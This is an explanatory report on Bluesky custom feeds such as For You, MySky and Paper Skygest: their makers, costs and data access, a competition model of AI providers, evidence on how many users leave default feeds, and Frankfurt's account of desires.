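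MySky's makers don't claim to be neutral. DiResta and Kramer write that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place", and *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (Stray, 2026) describes the aim as an algorithm designed for both individual and public good. MySky is therefore meant to serve people other than the reader too, which is not an explicit aim of For You.

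Tech and Social Cohesion see a problem with using a single score for the whole public. Different disagreements matter in Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi, so one definition of constructive posts is unlikely to suit all three. The longer-term plan is for MySky to identify which groups in a community are talking past each other and look for posts that people on both sides respond to well. These people's reactions would replace some of the makers' judgment, but MySky would need new rules for combining them, such as which groups count and how much approval a post needs from each.

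### Paper Skygest and the people you follow

Paper Skygest gives readers more control than For You does, because it shows posts only from accounts they choose to follow. It selects those accounts' posts about academic papers and shows the newest first. A post qualifies if it links to a site that hosts journals or preprints (papers shared before peer review) or contains at least three keywords typical of announcements of new research.

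Paper Skygest relies on follows, which keeps out many unwanted posts. Greenwood and Garg found that about 96 percent of Bluesky posts linking to arXiv, a large preprint server, came from accounts that were visibly bots, such as those that post every new paper in a field. These posts would make up most of a keyword feed open to everyone, but Paper Skygest readers see them only if they follow the bots.

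The makers still had to decide for everyone what counts as a post about a paper. Their filter is public and works well for posts that link to a journal, but it could easily miss a historian's post announcing a book in her own words. The makers also limit how much space one person can take, which a plain chronological feed does not do. The server collects the ten latest paper posts from each account the reader follows, sorts them all by time, and keeps the first 150. Someone who shares twenty papers in a day therefore gets at most ten places.

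If the accounts a reader follows have produced fewer than ten suitable posts, Paper Skygest adds a default feed at the end, drawn from the recommendations for twenty other users selected at random. A newcomer who follows very few accounts therefore sees mostly posts recommended to other people.

Greenwood and Garg tested whether the feed changes what people do by comparing users' likes in the week before they first opened Paper Skygest with those in the week after. The 796 users in the comparison were already liking both posts about research and other posts. On average, they liked 0.56 more posts about papers in the second week (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.78). That increase could have come from using Bluesky more in general, so the researchers also measured the share of all likes that went to posts about papers, which rose by 3.5 percentage points (interval 1.9 to 5.0).

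These effects are small, though half an extra like a week is less trivial than it sounds, since users like under one percent of the paper posts the feed shows them. The bigger doubt is whether the feed caused the effects, because people weren't assigned to it at random. Someone who has just decided to keep up with research might install Paper Skygest and also like more papers, which would raise both numbers even if the feed did nothing. Looking at the share of likes rules out a general increase in activity as the explanation, but not a new interest in research. A randomized trial could settle the question, and Greenwood and Garg built the system so that it can run such trials.

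Their data on position may matter more for authors. Users were four times as likely to like the first post in the feed as one that never got higher than fifth. Paper Skygest orders posts by time, so the top post isn't there because an algorithm predicted that people would like it, as it would be on most platforms. Some people may open the feed because a friend has just announced a paper, which would exaggerate the effect. If position causes most of the difference, a researcher who posts just before her colleagues check their phones gets several times the response of one who posts a few hours earlier. Chronological order is simple and easy to check, but it doesn't treat authors equally.

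### Two posts in four feeds

A feed for the keyword "water" would show the local reporter's thread about the town's water supply but not the celebrity's joke. It would also show many unrelated posts, such as ones about water polo. In For You, the joke's popularity would lower its rank if the penalty is above 0, and the thread's chance of appearing would depend on whether people who share the reader's taste had found it. MySky would probably score the thread higher for constructiveness and the joke higher for engagement. Paper Skygest would leave out the joke and would show the thread only if the reader follows the reporter and the thread links to a study of the water.

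In each case the reader chose the feed, but not how it ranks the two posts. Only MySky gives weight to anything like the town's interest, and it does so through a general score for good conversation, which might also be high for a thoughtful thread about a town on another continent.

Choosing a feed is like choosing a newspaper, at least for readers. A subscriber accepts an editor's judgment about thousands of stories, and few people think her freedom to choose a paper is an illusion. Choice also settles some disputes. If two people disagree about how much outrage they want, one can use MySky with constructiveness turned up and the other can use For You, and both can easily switch feeds.

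Being able to choose a feed doesn't settle disputes among people who use the same one. Spacecowboy ran a test for more than a month in which one group of users got a modified version of For You. Users pressed "show more" 5.7 percent more often with the new version (43,795 times against 41,425) and "show less" 5.2 percent less often (160,938 against 169,848). Spacecowboy was pleased, with good reason, but totals like these can hide a minority who preferred the old version. If a maker adopts whichever version does better overall, that minority gets the version they like less. X faces the same problem when it changes a weight for all its users. The main difference is that someone who dislikes the new For You can stop using it without leaving Bluesky.

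MySky's sliders go further by letting two people use the same feed with different weights. Its makers also plan to let users describe the feed they want in their own words and have a language model score posts against the description. A reader could then replace the makers' definition of "constructive" with her own. She would still depend on other people for much of the rest of her feed, because a model that predicts engagement normally learns from many users' past behaviour, one of MySky's sources is whatever is popular, and most people will probably start from the default settings.

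A reader could avoid nearly all of this by writing a keyword feed just for herself. No one else's likes would affect it, and she would be its maker. Frequent posters would still crowd out the others unless she wrote a rule to prevent it, and she would have to do the upkeep that Wiggins wanted to get away from. A feed that spares her that work needs another basis for choosing posts, which in these examples is either other people's likes or the maker's idea of a good post.

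## Who builds custom feeds, who pays and who holds the data

Unpaid hobbyists usually build the custom feeds that other Bluesky users rely on. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 feed makers and two developers of feed-building tools, and collected data on 88,302 custom feeds by 41,955 makers.

### Many feeds, few readers

Bluesky doesn't reveal who has pinned or opened a feed, so Zhou and colleagues count the people who liked it as its subscribers. By that measure, the median feed in their January 2026 data has three subscribers, the mean is 26.9, and only 121 feeds have more than 1,000. Likes are a rough substitute, because some people like a feed once and never return, and others read one every day without liking it. No feed in the data had more than 50,757 likes, but a few months later Spacecowboy reported that about 72,000 people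 were opening For You every day.

The averages also overstate how many likes a typical feed gets. They evidently cover only the 49,069 feeds with at least one like, because the average of 26.9 likes per feed is the total of 1,319,921 likes divided by that number. The other 39,233 feeds, 44 percent of the total, had no likes. Including them would probably lower the median to one.

In the same study, 78.8 percent of feeds had no active consumers, defined as people who liked the feed and also liked or replied to at least one of its most recent posts (up to 500). This includes feeds with no likes, which can't have active consumers. Among feeds with at least one like, the share without active consumers works out to about 62 percent. Some feeds without active consumers may still have readers, since plenty of people read without liking anything.

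Quelle and Bovet (2025), in *Bluesky*, found 39,639 feeds by 18,352 makers in data up to May 2024, when the network had about five million users. The number of feeds has more than doubled since then, but the number of accounts has grown more than sixfold, to 33 million, so there are now fewer than three feeds per thousand accounts, down from about eight. Feeds with at least one like averaged about 15 likes in 2024 and 27 in 2026. (The 2024 table gives the average as two, but two of its rows seem to have been swapped.) The most popular feed's share of all likes fell from 5.5 to 3.8 percent, so by this measure no single feed appears to be taking over.

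### The people behind the feeds

Some feed makers mainly want to deliver content. They set a rule, check that it finds good posts, and then mostly leave it alone. Others look after a community, which means welcoming newcomers, removing spam and talking to people who break the rules. One compared the job to being a librarian who makes sure nobody is yelling. Another had sent thousands of messages explaining how feeds work to people who posted about a fandom, and admitted that they couldn't keep doing this.

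Twenty of the 24 makers interviewed belong to the community group, but in the wider data, 67.5 percent of feeds contain no recent post by their own maker. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that most makers only want to deliver content. The interviews probably attracted the most committed people. Nineteen of the 24 had a feed with at least 100 likes, while about three percent of all liked feeds have that many.

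Posts in feeds where the maker also posts get more likes, reposts and replies, with a median of 11.94 per post against 1.56 in other feeds. Active makers may well be part of the reason, but abandoned feeds also lower the median for other feeds, and popular people's posts attract likes in any feed.

All but one of the feed makers interviewed use keywords, in some cases with a list of approved accounts. Twenty-one rely on an outside tool. Some of these makers don't fully understand the search pattern they wrote, so they avoid changing it. The claim that keyword feeds dominate the whole network is harder to establish. It rests on the interviews and on work from 2024, because the researchers couldn't draw meaningful conclusions when they tried to classify every feed with a language model.

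*Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Tyson and colleagues, 2024) found that one tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85.86 percent of the 40,398 feeds examined, and the top three tools hosted 95.8 percent. Only 0.09 percent of the feeds, or about 36, were personalized, but these were among the most popular. The tools didn't automate personalization, so most people who made personalized feeds had to run them themselves.

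### Thirty dollars a month, or thousands

For You costs about $30 a month to run: $20 for electricity, $7 for a small rented server that passes on requests, and $3 for domain names. The feed runs on a gaming PC in Spacecowboy's living room. Renting a similar machine would cost $245 a month. The $30 works out to about 0.04 cents a month for each of the feed's 72,000 daily users, not counting the price of the PC or Spacecowboy's time.

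For You costs this little to run partly because its method is simple. It uses a record of who liked which posts over the last 90 days, and it keeps nearly all the data it needs for recommendations in memory. Spacecowboy estimates that, with a slightly cruder calculation, the same PC could serve everyone active on Bluesky, about a million people a day. One person can do this as a hobby, which is striking given Hogg and colleagues' doubts about what a small startup could handle, although Bluesky has far fewer posts than X.

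MySky is much more expensive because it also analyzes the content of posts. Running all of its software means collecting, analyzing and indexing every post on the network as it appears, which costs thousands of dollars a month, according to the AT Protocol article. The article therefore recommends that most developers start with MySky's shared API. The shared API makes sophisticated feeds far cheaper to build but carries the same risk of uniformity as Keller's shared database.

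Tools that host other people's feeds are under the most financial strain because their costs rise with every feed they host. In March 2026, SkyFeed's developer wrote that the service was struggling, although it still hosted more feeds than any other. The following month, Graze and two direct competitors, SkyFeed and Bluesky Feed Creator, jointly appealed for money. One developer, whose tool hosted thousands of feeds, told Zhou and colleagues that about 150 sponsors had covered most of the server bill until growth around the US elections pushed costs beyond what donations could pay for. Bluesky had once given the project $1,000, which lasted a couple of months. If a tool like this shut down, thousands of feeds could disappear at once, even if their makers wanted to keep them.

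Graze lets makers sell advertisements in their feeds at a price they set. The maker of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds estimates having earned $2,000 to $3,000 this way in a year, and gives about half to projects that develop the protocol. Advertisements are roughly two percent of the feed's posts. The maker approves each one, and readers can hide them by muting a hashtag. Bluesky Feed Creator charges for advanced features instead, and puts an advertisement for itself, which makers can't remove, after every 100 posts.

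Many feed makers don't want to sell advertising, particularly around art that other people made. Others doubt it would work. One said that if a feed only matches hashtags, "people will just build the same feed themselves, ad-free." Readers benefit because no one can charge them much for a simple feed that is easy to copy, but this leaves little money for anyone to build a better one. Keller had a similar worry in 2021.

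### What Bluesky can see

Zhou and colleagues distinguish three powers over a feed: the power to host (control the servers it runs on), the power to curate (control how it selects and ranks posts) and the power to contribute (put a post into a feed that other people read).

| Feed | Who hosts | Who curates | Who can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's main feed | TikTok | TikTok | Anyone can post, but TikTok decides who sees it |
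| A feed that delivers content | Maker or outside tool | Maker | Readers have no direct way |
| A community feed | Maker or outside tool | Maker | Readers, for example with a hashtag or reply |
| A personal feed-building tool | Reader's own device or server | Reader | Only the reader's own feed is affected |

Custom feeds take control of hosting and curation away from the platform, but people who use someone else's feed don't gain that control. One maker turned a joke feed into one about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another maker worried that someone could buy a popular feed and use it to push an agenda without its subscribers finding out.

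A maker's power to curate also depends on what data they have. Posts, likes and follows are public, but only Bluesky's own systems automatically receive data on what people click on and look at, which helps Discover, the company's own personalized feed. Suppose a maker's server returns 30 posts and the reader likes one. The maker can't tell whether she read the other 29 and didn't care for them or put her phone away after the third post, though a ranking algorithm should treat those cases very differently.

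The study also attributes Bluesky's advantage to its hosting of 98.9 percent of users' data in 2024, but that figure, from Balduf and colleagues, is the share of usernames ending in bsky.social. In any case, outsiders can download most of what users' data servers hold.

Bluesky has begun to share more data. The maker of one personalized feed told the researchers that they could previously see that someone had liked a post and had used the feed at around that time, but not whether the like came from the feed. Bluesky now sends this maker the same detailed interaction data that it uses for Discover. If makers receive data only about their own feeds, as this account suggests, a new feed still starts with almost no data, while Discover can learn from everyone who already uses it.

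For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky as the researchers were finishing their paper. How much this matters is unclear. The researchers see it as a sign that even an open system reproduces the personalized feeds of the big platforms, but it is also a sign that a hobbyist can compete using mostly public likes.

Giving makers more data reduces readers' privacy, and readers may not want a stranger who runs a feed on a gaming PC to know which posts they lingered on. One of the tool developers would rather nobody collected this data, and worries that it will end up in personalized advertising. Zhou and colleagues suggest sharing only totals, such as how many people clicked on a post and how many scrolled past it. This would protect readers better, but totals would be less useful for a feed that tailors posts to each person.

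### What competition could deliver

Supporters of a market of rankers hope it will serve readers well even if the makers don't care about readers' interests, because readers can switch to another ranker. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) work out when this is true for AI systems in general.

In their model, a user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't know. Several AI providers know more about these facts. Each has its own interests in what she does and commits in advance to a way of answering her. In the version closest to picking a feed, she then tries them all and uses only the one that serves her best. Providers care only about what she ends up doing, so they gain nothing from being picked in itself.

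The main condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' interests comes close to the user's own. Call her benefit u and the providers' benefits U₁ to Uₖ. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state of the world

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

where ε is the error. No provider has to want what she wants, as long as their biases cancel out in some mix. The result concerns Nash equilibria, situations in which no provider can do better by changing its own policy alone. In every such equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a provider that shared her interests perfectly.

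The paper's example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies, and it works with just two companies. In this version, which uses invented numbers, half the patients need drug A, half need drug B, and the doctor can't tell who needs which. The right drug is worth 0.5 and the wrong one 0.3. Each company cares about patients too, but gets an extra 0.4 when the doctor prescribes its own drug.

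| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's benefit | Company A | Company B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A | B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The average of the two companies is always 0.2 above the doctor's benefit, so the condition holds exactly with c = −0.2.

If company A had the only system, it would do best by recommending drug A to everyone, getting 0.8 on average compared with 0.7 for honest advice. The doctor would learn nothing and get 0.4. If company B then offers an equally useless system and the doctor stays with A's, company B gets only 0.4. If B's system gives honest advice instead, the doctor switches to it, her benefit rises to 0.5, and company B gets 0.7. Once both systems give honest advice, neither company can gain by going back, because the doctor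 would use the other company's system.

The general proof uses the same reasoning. If the user were doing much worse than she could, any provider could win her over by offering the ideal policy. Her gain would raise the weighted average of the providers' benefits, so at least one provider would be better off switching to that policy.

The example fails if the companies share a bias. Suppose we add some patients who need no drug, for whom either drug is worth 0.3 and no treatment is worth 0.5. For the other patients, no drug is as bad as the wrong one. Both companies still earn their extra 0.4 only from prescriptions. The best mix now has an error of 0.1, so the theorem allows the doctor to do 0.2 worse than the ideal. That is the whole difference between the right treatment and the wrong one, so the theorem no longer guarantees her anything useful.

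### Do Bluesky's feeds meet the conditions?

The biases of two news feeds with opposite political slants might cancel out. But if both earn money from every advertisement a reader scrolls past, both gain when she keeps scrolling. Adding more feeds with the same business model wouldn't correct that shared bias. Bluesky's lack of money may be an advantage in this respect, because feeds run by a hobbyist, a research project and a gaming-community volunteer probably don't share one bias. That variety could shrink if advertising becomes the usual way to pay for feeds.

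The theory also works only if providers respond when they lose users. Company B became honest because it was losing out. Many Bluesky makers set up a feed and leave it, and one told Zhou and colleagues that the numbers don't really affect what they do. Such a maker has no reason to improve a feed when a better one appears. Readers can still switch to the better feed, but only if someone has built it and they can find it. Several makers complained that Bluesky does little to help people find feeds. One said new users see the same top feeds as two years ago, all in English and often about the US.

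Readers also can't compare feeds as thoroughly as the user in the model compares providers. Most feeds don't publish their rules, and a maker can change them after a reader has chosen a feed, as the joke feed's subscribers discovered.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users and to providers with different information. Its guarantee is only as good as what an ideal provider could do with the information all providers have in common. On Bluesky, that information is mostly public posts, likes and follows. If Discover can use private data to make better recommendations than anyone else, competition doesn't guarantee that readers get the full benefit of that data, because Discover only has to be better than what its rivals can offer.

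The second paper also finds that the guarantee holds when providers tailor their policy to each user, but can fail when they offer everyone the same one. A provider may then withhold information that would help all its users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it. The theory is therefore more encouraging about personalized feeds, such as For You and MySky, than about keyword feeds, which are the same for everyone, but personalized feeds have had the fewest suppliers.

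Both papers test their conditions on opinion surveys, and the first finds that a mix of several language models' answers matches people's opinions better than any single model's answers do. That makes the condition more plausible for opinions but gives little evidence that it holds for commercial interests, since a model's survey answers don't show what its owner earns when someone keeps scrolling.

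Even if competition worked perfectly, it would serve each reader by her own measure and give other people's interests no weight of their own.

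## How many users leave the default feed

Most people seem to keep the default feed, the ranking they get without choosing one, but the evidence is patchy. A few feed makers on Bluesky report how many people use their feeds each day, one academic survey covers X, and the other large platforms don't appear to publish how many people choose another feed.

### Daily readers on Bluesky

For You has about 72,000 daily users, and MySky has over 60,000. Their share of Bluesky's users depends on how those users are counted. Spacecowboy compares For You's readers with the roughly one million accounts that like something on Bluesky each day. The Desk's *Bluesky experiences cooling period after catering to progressive viewpoints* (2026) gives two larger figures for Bluesky's mobile app, both estimated by the data company Similarweb.

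| Compared with | Size | For You | MySky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that like something each day | about 1 million | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Daily app users, July 2026 | about 3 million | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Monthly app users, June 2026 | 10.4 million | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison because both its figures count daily users. The top row doesn't give a true share because the 72,000 includes people who read For You without liking anything, while the million excludes them.

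Even the 2.4 percent is a rough estimate. Similarweb's figure leaves out people who use Bluesky only in a web browser, while For You's count presumably includes them. The dates don't match either. Spacecowboy's figure is from around April 2026, and the app's daily use fell by 25.6 percent in the year to July. At the start of that year the app had about 4 million daily users, and 72,000 would have been 1.8 percent of them. For You's share in April was probably between 1.8 and 2.4 percent. A feed's share can also rise without any new readers if other people stop using the app.

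Some people use both For You and MySky, so adding the two audiences would count them twice. Together, the feeds reach between 2.4 and 4.4 percent of daily app users, depending on the overlap.

None of this shows how many people have left the default. A Bluesky user can pin For You next to Discover and read both on the same day. Spacecowboy counts anyone who loads the feed once, although the average of 22 requests per user per day suggests that many people use it much more than that. Bluesky also has a chronological feed of followed accounts (Fortune, 2024), and someone who reads only that feed has avoided Discover without using a custom feed. The smaller custom feeds must have some readers too, but Bluesky doesn't appear to publish how people divide their time among these feeds.

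How readers found a feed also matters. If Bluesky showed a feed to every newcomer, its audience would reflect Bluesky's choices more than readers' search for something better. Paper Skygest spread as users reposted and recommended it, according to Greenwood and Garg. MySky's growth is harder to explain. Stray announced the 60,000 figure on August 28, 2026, and mentions promoting the project, but not where. The newsletter articles by Tech and Social Cohesion and by DiResta and Kramer came out in September, as did the AT Protocol article, so they can't have produced that audience. It is unclear whether Bluesky also promoted MySky inside the app.

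### One survey on X, and little elsewhere

The best figure for a large platform comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a study of nearly 5,000 X users. Before the experiment began in July 2023, 76 percent of participants said they used the algorithmic For You feed, X's default, and 24 percent said they used the chronological feed.

A quarter is a far larger share than For You or MySky has reached on Bluesky. But the figure is three years old and comes from Americans on a survey company's panel who used X at least several times a month and reported their own settings. Those on the chronological feed used X more often than the others, and more of them had a college education (63 versus 56 percent) and used X for hard news (73 versus 68 percent). If heavy users are more likely to switch, the share among everyone with an account is probably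 lower.

Switching away from the default feed may have been unusually easy on X in 2023. The alternative was a tab in the app, and it resembled Twitter's feed before the company introduced an algorithm, so longtime users already knew what they would get.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to work out someone's interests. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube must all offer one, but none seems to have published how many people use it. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into how users interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to a feed without profiling.

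Legally required audits don't fill this gap. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes YouTube's auditors, who changed the options and confirmed that the recommendations changed too. This test shows that the control works, but it doesn't measure whether users find it.

Platforms have also added their own controls, but data on their use is equally scarce. Threads, Meta's rival to X, lets people build feeds from keywords and selected profiles and pin up to 128 feeds, according to EMARKETER's *Threads launches custom feeds, seeking boost amid Bluesky gains*. Threads had 147 million daily users in July 2026, so if even one percent used custom feeds, that would be about 1.5 million people, more than ten times the combined audience of For You and MySky. But Meta doesn't appear to have said how many people have built or pinned a feed, or how many have changed Instagram's settings for the topics they see.

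*Measuring Risk* (2026), a Knight-Georgetown Institute report on evidence from US lawsuits and EU filings, says Meta correctly predicted that 99 percent of teenagers would not use an optional feature that reminds them to take a break. The figure gives some idea of how low uptake of an optional control can be, although a break reminder is not a feed and teenagers may have particular reasons for not wanting one. Meta's prediction also suggests that a company offering an optional control may be able to roughly predict how little it will change.

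### Why people might stay

Low uptake could mean that people don't know about the alternatives, can't be bothered to switch, keep getting switched back, dislike the alternatives, or are content with what they have. These explanations call for different remedies, but counting users doesn't show which ones apply.

Lack of awareness may keep some users on the default feed. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research which found that many people don't know what options they have for personalizing their feeds. The effort of switching may also put users off. A Bluesky user has to hear about a custom feed or search for it, then pin it, and building one requires an outside tool. Zhou and colleagues point out that people mostly open a feed for entertainment, which is a poor time to ask them for effort, and that they may not be able to say what they want from it. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital-rights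 groups, argues in a complaint about YouTube that a setting isn't good enough if users have to hunt through menus for it.

A platform could separate ignorance from effort with a simple experiment. It would divide users at random into three groups. One group gets no message, another gets a message saying that a different feed exists, and the last gets the same message with a button that switches feeds immediately. Suppose that a month later 2, 3 and 11 percent of the groups are using the other feed. The information would then have added one percentage point and the button another eight, so effort would matter far more than ignorance. (Some people tap whatever button appears, which is why it's worth waiting a month before counting.)

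Usage figures can understate how many people want to leave the default feed when the app keeps switching them back to it. Suppose 10 percent of users prefer the feed without profiling, but the app returns to the default every time they open it, and they switch on only one visit in five. On an average day, about 2 percent of visits would use the alternative. To measure the effect of these resets, researchers could follow people who switch once and compare how many still use the alternative a month later, with and without resets. Facebook and Instagram used to switch users back at every session, but Bits of Freedom, the digital-rights group that took Meta to court over this, reports that Dutch users can now keep a chronological feed. Comparing Dutch and Belgian users would not isolate the effect of resets, because Meta also had to make the option easier to find in the Netherlands.

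The alternative feed may also be worse than the default. When TikTok announced its feed without personalization for EU users, Tubefilter (2023) described it as a mix of videos popular in the user's area and videos from accounts they follow. A user in Lyon who watches videos about restoring old furniture may find few of them among the videos popular there. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) lists problems with chronological feeds, including spam and a bias toward whatever is newest, and points out that such a feed makes little sense on YouTube or Netflix. It also warns that a ban on profiling, read strictly, might exclude even a chronological feed of followed accounts, because a list of follows reveals a person's interests. A platform that read the ban this way could offer only a very crude alternative.

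To test this explanation, a researcher could give people the alternative for several weeks, long enough to get used to it, and then let them choose with one tap. If nearly everyone returns to the default, the alternative probably suits them less. A second test could offer a better alternative and leave the menu as it was. If many more people then switched, the quality of the old alternative had kept them from switching.

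The remaining explanation is contentment, meaning that users know about the other feeds, could switch easily, and prefer the default. A platform could test for this by starting half its new users on feed A and half on feed B, explaining both, and putting a switch at the top of the screen. If 90 percent of each half stay where they started, most of them would have stayed with either feed, so their staying is little evidence of which one they prefer. If 80 percent of each half end up on A, users prefer A and act on that preference. Such an experiment can't by itself settle whether someone who stays put approves of the feed.

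Platforms could run most of these tests in a few weeks, but they have mixed incentives. KGI found that TikTok's leadership at first required new screen-time tools to reduce usage by no more than 5 percent. A company with such a limit has some reason to prefer that few people use an effective control. In comments on draft European guidelines, Meta objected to a requirement to present feeds with and without profiling equally, arguing that the law contains no such duty and that equal presentation threatens intuitive design. Meta may be right about the law, but equal presentation would come close to the test for contentment.

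### When researchers change the feed

Two experiments moved people to another feed instead of waiting for them to choose it. They were designed to study politics, but they also provide evidence on whether the alternative feed is worse.

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to switch some Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary of the results, which were published in 2023, the political content these users saw changed substantially and they engaged less with the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

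Lower engagement with the chronological feed isn't enough to tell which feed served people better. It is equally consistent with the chronological feed being a worse product and with the ranked feed having kept people scrolling for longer than they wanted to.

Gauthier and colleagues, working without X's cooperation, randomly assigned participants to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In the final survey, about 85 percent said they had mostly or always done so. Because some participants started on one feed and some on the other, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from switching it off. Each figure in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

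| Outcome | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every result in the middle column is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and none in the last column is. A small sample can't explain the missing effects of switching the algorithm off, because 3,759 people started on the algorithmic feed, compared with 1,206 on the chronological one. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved it 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved the index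 about 0.02 in the same direction, a change indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

The asymmetry is less clear for how much people used X. Both results favor the algorithm, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 5.2 estimate is 0.7 to 9.7, so the true effects could be fairly similar in size.

Among people who started on the default algorithmic feed, 78.9 percent of those who moved to the chronological feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 80.5 percent of those who stayed (last column). The researchers also found no significant effect on life satisfaction. If the chronological feed had been much worse for these users, their use would probably have dropped more, even though they were paid to keep the setting. So the chronological feed being worse probably isn't the main reason three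 quarters of people on X were using the algorithm in 2023. They may instead not have known about the alternative, found switching too much effort, or been content with the default.

The researchers attribute the political asymmetry to people continuing to follow accounts they found through the algorithm. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off doesn't remove these follows, which may be why it changed so little.

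This is partly an inference. The study didn't move anyone onto the algorithm and then back. People who had picked the chronological feed may also differ from the rest, for example in how much they like to be in control, and may react differently to the same posts. The researchers found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but they had no measure of personality.

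If they are right, leaving a default is harder than the uptake figures suggest. A Bluesky user who spends a year on Discover, follows two hundred people she finds there and then moves to Paper Skygest will see papers chosen from those people's posts, so Discover will still have influenced whose posts her new feed can rank. MySky also depends partly on whom a reader follows.

### Who decides for those who stay

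Similarweb estimates that X had 123.7 million daily mobile users in July 2026. If the 2023 share still held and applied worldwide, which is a big assumption, about 94 million of them would use the default feed. X still has to balance the interests of readers, authors and the public when it ranks posts for these users, even though they could choose another feed.

Suppose a thousand residents of a town use a platform whose default feed ranks a celebrity's joke above a reporter's thread about the water supply. If 5 percent of them switch to a feed that prefers the thread, 50 people see the thread first and the other 950 still see the joke first. Those 50 have the ranking they want, but hardly anything has changed for the reporter. Her best hope of reaching the town is still to persuade whoever sets the default to change it.

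A few people leaving can sometimes protect the many who stay. A shop that raises its prices may lose only its most attentive customers, but if it loses enough sales, it will lower prices for everyone. This probably works less well for feeds on a shared network. Someone who switches from Discover to For You is still using Bluesky, and the X users whom the researchers moved off the algorithm kept using X about as much as before. The company loses some influence over what these people read but doesn't necessarily lose them as users, so it has less reason to improve the default for everyone else, though it might still copy a popular feed's ideas.

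People who leave the default feed usually arrive at another default. MySky's makers chose the starting positions of its sliders, which gives them some of the "tremendous power in default settings" that they describe in their part of DiResta and Kramer's article. They don't appear to have published how many readers have moved the sliders. If few have, one research team's idea of a good balance determines the ranking for nearly all of them, even though they chose to leave the default feed.

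## What choosing an algorithm reveals about what a person wants

People often click on posts that they wish didn't tempt them, and a platform that learns from clicks will show them more such posts. Supporters of user-chosen ranking can argue that a person's choice of algorithm is better evidence of what she wants than her clicks are, because she can make it calmly, before any post has caught her attention.

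### Wanting something and wanting to want it

This argument relies on a distinction that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), between wanting to do something and wanting to have that want. Sider's teaching handout, *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines Frankfurt's terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do a certain thing, such as opening a post that mocks the other party. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that actually leads her to act, and she has a second-order volition if she wants a particular desire to be her will.

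Someone can want to have a desire (a second-order desire) without wanting to act on it (a second-order volition). For example, a journalist who writes about online outrage might want to feel drawn to it so that she understands her readers, but not want to spend her evenings on it.

Frankfurt's best-known examples are two drug addicts who both want to take the drug and want to abstain, and who both take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on her desire to abstain. The other, whom he calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire she acts on.

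Clicks show which desire a reader acted on, but not whether she is glad she did. If she turns up MySky's slider for constructive posts, knowing that she would have clicked on many of the posts it pushes down, she seems to be choosing which desire she wants to act on.

Many choices of feed reveal less than this. Someone who picks a feed about birds may only want to see birds, which is a first-order desire. Someone who picks feeds as carelessly as she clicks on posts is still a wanton.

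Some clicks are also more considered than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the survey of 715 X users, compares people's stated values with the values in posts they reacted to. It uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For likes, the correlation was 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, not far below the 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed. Reposts matched stated values at least as well as likes did. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. These figures come from only 961 actions by 149 people, but they suggest that X could match its feed more closely to users' stated values by giving replies less weight, without asking anyone to choose an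 algorithm.

### Why a longer visit can be a worse one

A platform that wanted only to benefit its users could still make them worse off by maximizing engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a model that divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self.

The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each post, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, the reflective self can leave. The paper calls p "moreishness", the quality that makes it hard to eat just one potato chip.

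While the user is interested, each post is worth v to her on average, and after each post her interest continues with probability q. Every post also costs her W, the value of whatever else she would have done with the time. Once her interest runs out, further posts are worth nothing to her but still cost W. The averages are:

posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

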